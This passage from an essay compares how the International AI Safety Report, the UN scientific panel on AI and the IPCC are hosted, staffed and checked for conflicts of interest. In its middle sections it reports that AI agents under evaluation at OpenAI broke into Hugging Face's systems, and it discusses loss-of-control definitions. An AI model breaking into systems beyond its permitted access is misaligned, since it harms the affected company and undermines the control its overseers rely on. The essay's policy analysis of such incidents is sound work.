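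The same distinction would suit the Report. The claim about the competition and the faulty arithmetic on algorithmic efficiency would go through the error procedure. The half-hour figure for tasks that AI agents can complete needs its success rate added, but the better results of newer models belong in an update. A page of errata would take almost no work to maintain. It might embarrass the writers a little, but a careful reader should trust an assessment with a few listed errors more than one that appears to have none.

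### A temporary home in Britain

In early 2025 the UK government wrote that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It also said that Bengio would continue as Chair for 2025. He was still Chair when the 2026 report appeared, but there seems to be no public statement of how long he will stay or who would choose his successor.

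Britain still seems to be the main host, though the opening pages of the 2026 report do not list its cost or funders. This arrangement has produced two full editions without the organisers having to negotiate a budget with thirty governments. But a British minister looking for savings could end it quickly. The IPCC has 195 member countries and would survive the departure of any one of them, although losing a country that paid a large share of the budget would be difficult.

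No date for a third edition seems to be public either. The UK government has mentioned future reports, which suggests that the organisers intend to produce one. The lack of a date is only weak evidence against this, because planning for the 2026 report began in February 2025, a year before publication, and the organisers could be following a similar schedule now. Still, an official who wants to build the Report into a yearly review of AI policy can't be sure that there will be a new edition to use.

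Each possible new home would have a drawback. A move to Mila would make the Report more dependent on Bengio. The OECD worked with the writers on the scenarios for 2030 and has experience of running large assessments. But China is not a member, and its officials might take less interest in a report run by a group of mostly rich democracies. The UN would be the obvious international home, but it now has its own assessment.

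### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, and it can issue shorter thematic briefs. Like the Report, it may not prescribe policy. Its annual report feeds into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum created by the same resolution. The forum's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, brought together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

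The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes how the UN chose the members:

1. From 25 September to 31 October 2025, the UN held an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.
2. The UN assessed the applicants' expertise. It also looked for a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to nominations from governments.
3. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people.
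4. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2.
5. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

About one applicant in 65 got a place on the UN's AI panel, and no more than two members may share a nationality. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* gives their term as three years. A researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta who had never met Bengio could apply to the panel, but not to the Report's writing group. Politics still played a part, since governments could nominate people and then voted on the complete list, though not on individuals.

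### Who settles the UN panel's text

Governments appoint the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but do not approve what they write. The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its FAQ page. In this respect the panel is much closer to the Report than to the IPCC.

Governments disagreed over this choice. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the new panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left out how the panel would make its rules. The panel's co-chairs and up to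 three vice-chairs have to write and administer the rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules.

The table compares the three bodies.

| | The Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Agreement at the Bletchley Park summit | General Assembly resolution | Two UN bodies, with governments as members |
| Who chooses the experts | The Chair chooses the writers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Committees that governments elect |
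| Who settles the text | The Chair, under the 2024 rules | The members, by a method they have not explained | Authors, but governments approve the summaries |
| Contributors' interests | Affiliations only | Members must disclose, but declarations are not public | Confidential forms, reviewed internally |

The Report is therefore clearer about who has the last word than the UN panel, which has a much stronger mandate. Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, complain that the panel's first report presents a smooth consensus and adds only that "no member endorses every point". It does not show which points members disputed or how many had to agree before a sentence was included. When forty people can't agree, they need either a vote or someone to decide, and readers should know which method was used.

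### What the UN panel has published

The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting, which was fast for forty people who mostly meet online. The report covers seven areas, including the state of AI science, the economy, human rights, the environment and child safety. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the web page introducing the document, describes it as the beginning of the work and schedules the next annual report for the second session of the Dialogue in May 2027.

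On 21 September the UN panel published its first thematic brief, about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, so the brief came out about ten weeks later. The panel examined what the incident showed about loss of control, and found that stopping the attack did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today. It did not predict a severe loss of control, and thought the incident might have a fairly ordinary lesson, that people had neglected basic cybersecurity.

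The Report's organisers introduced key updates for events like this, but no key update on it seems to have appeared. The UN panel has in effect taken over that job, at least for now. It published quickly, but thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out, and the panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version". If the UN keeps that version online beside the final one, outsiders will be able to see what the editing changed.

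The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also used stronger language than the Report, declaring in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". On the same day, some of its members warned against apocalyptic talk about AI. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. The IPCC uses calibrated language for that purpose, and Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt something like it.

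### Disputed interests

Members of the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. This rule is firmer than any the Report has published, but Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the preliminary report or the related documents. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that grew out of technology wealth) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They disclose in two sentences of their own article that one of them sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and that the outlet publishing the article has taken money from the Omidyar Network.

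By Oweke's count, four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. Barral's employer competes with OpenAI, so readers of the brief on the Hugging Face attack may want to know whether she helped write it. The Report's writing group avoids this problem.

In September, Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation in the British news outlet Byline Times. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* alleges that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it has assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but that word could cover anything from an old research grant to a current salary, and a headline is weak evidence of what the UN conceded.

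The alleged link is also indirect. A donor who once financed an AI company and also supports a panel member's research may have no wish to protect the company, and some donors support research on AI risk because the companies worry them. The funding could therefore make the member too lenient or too alarmed, or have no effect. Judging its influence would require knowing how much money was involved, when the member received it and whether they declared it. Published declarations would have provided much of this information.

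The IPCC has a similar dispute, even though it has the confidential forms and reviewing committee that the other two lack. The Guardian examined the 223 lead authors in the Working Group on limiting climate change and identified 20 cases that raised strong concerns about conflicts of interest, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. Several authors work for the oil company Saudi Aramco or have links to it. The IPCC lists one Aramco employee under Imperial College London, where he has an honorary post. In March 2026 the IPCC's committee had reported no conflicts among the authors selected for the next assessment.

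This case is a reason not to copy the IPCC's system unchanged, because a confidential review reassures only people who already trust the reviewers. The Report's organisers would do better to publish short declarations than to collect long ones in private.

### Two assessments under one chair

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper proposed a pair of assessments, and something close to that now exists, but Bengio leads both. He has less power over the UN assessment than over the Report, because he shares the UN chair with Ressa and 40 members elected them.

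Sharing a chair should make it easier to avoid duplication, and Bengio and colleagues gave the UN panel's broader remit as a reason to narrow the 2026 report. The panel's seven areas could cover most of the dropped topics, such as privacy, bias and the environment. However, Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's preliminary report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. If they are right, the Report has left topics to a body that has not properly covered them. The panel's next annual report may do better, since the first was produced quickly. Military AI would still be missing, because both bodies exclude it.

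A minister who hears the same warning from both bodies should also be careful about treating it as confirmation. They have different members and the UN panel is far more diverse, so its agreement adds some support. But the two share a leader, much of their literature and apparently some of their framing. Bengio explained the Hugging Face attack as a combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, which closely follows the three factors in the 2026 report's section on loss of control.

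The UN panel and the Report define loss of control differently, which could confuse people even more. For the UN panel, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The 2026 Report's definition applies only if regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An attack that people stopped within days could therefore partly meet the UN panel's definition but not the Report's. An official who read in February that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, and in September that the main risk factors had come together in a real system, might conclude that the Report had been badly wrong, even though the difference is partly due to new evidence and partly just vocabulary. Bengio is better placed than anyone to get the two bodies to use the same definition.

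Merging the Report with the UN panel would give it a mandate from nearly every country and a host that does not depend on one government's budget. It would not bring back the United States, which voted against the panel's members and whose technology adviser accuses the UN's Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The merger would also replace the Report's clear rule about who decides with rules that have not been written yet. For now it seems better to keep the two separate, and to give each its own chair once Bengio's term at the UN or his work on the Report ends, because officials would learn from the chairs' occasional disagreements.

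### Correction and continuity

The Report does not meet the corrections half of the tenth marker, because its published rules make nobody responsible for handling errors. Some errors may well be fixed when a reader reports them, but the reader is not guaranteed a reply and other people may never learn of the change. An errata page with a named editor and a deadline for replies would be enough.

The report has had more continuity than its formal arrangements provide for, because the organisers have kept publishing under the same Chair. But this depends on whether Bengio is willing to continue and the British government is willing to host. Even before the report has a permanent home, the participating countries could reduce the risk by agreeing on a fixed term for the Chair, a way of choosing the next one, and funding from several governments for at least two more editions.
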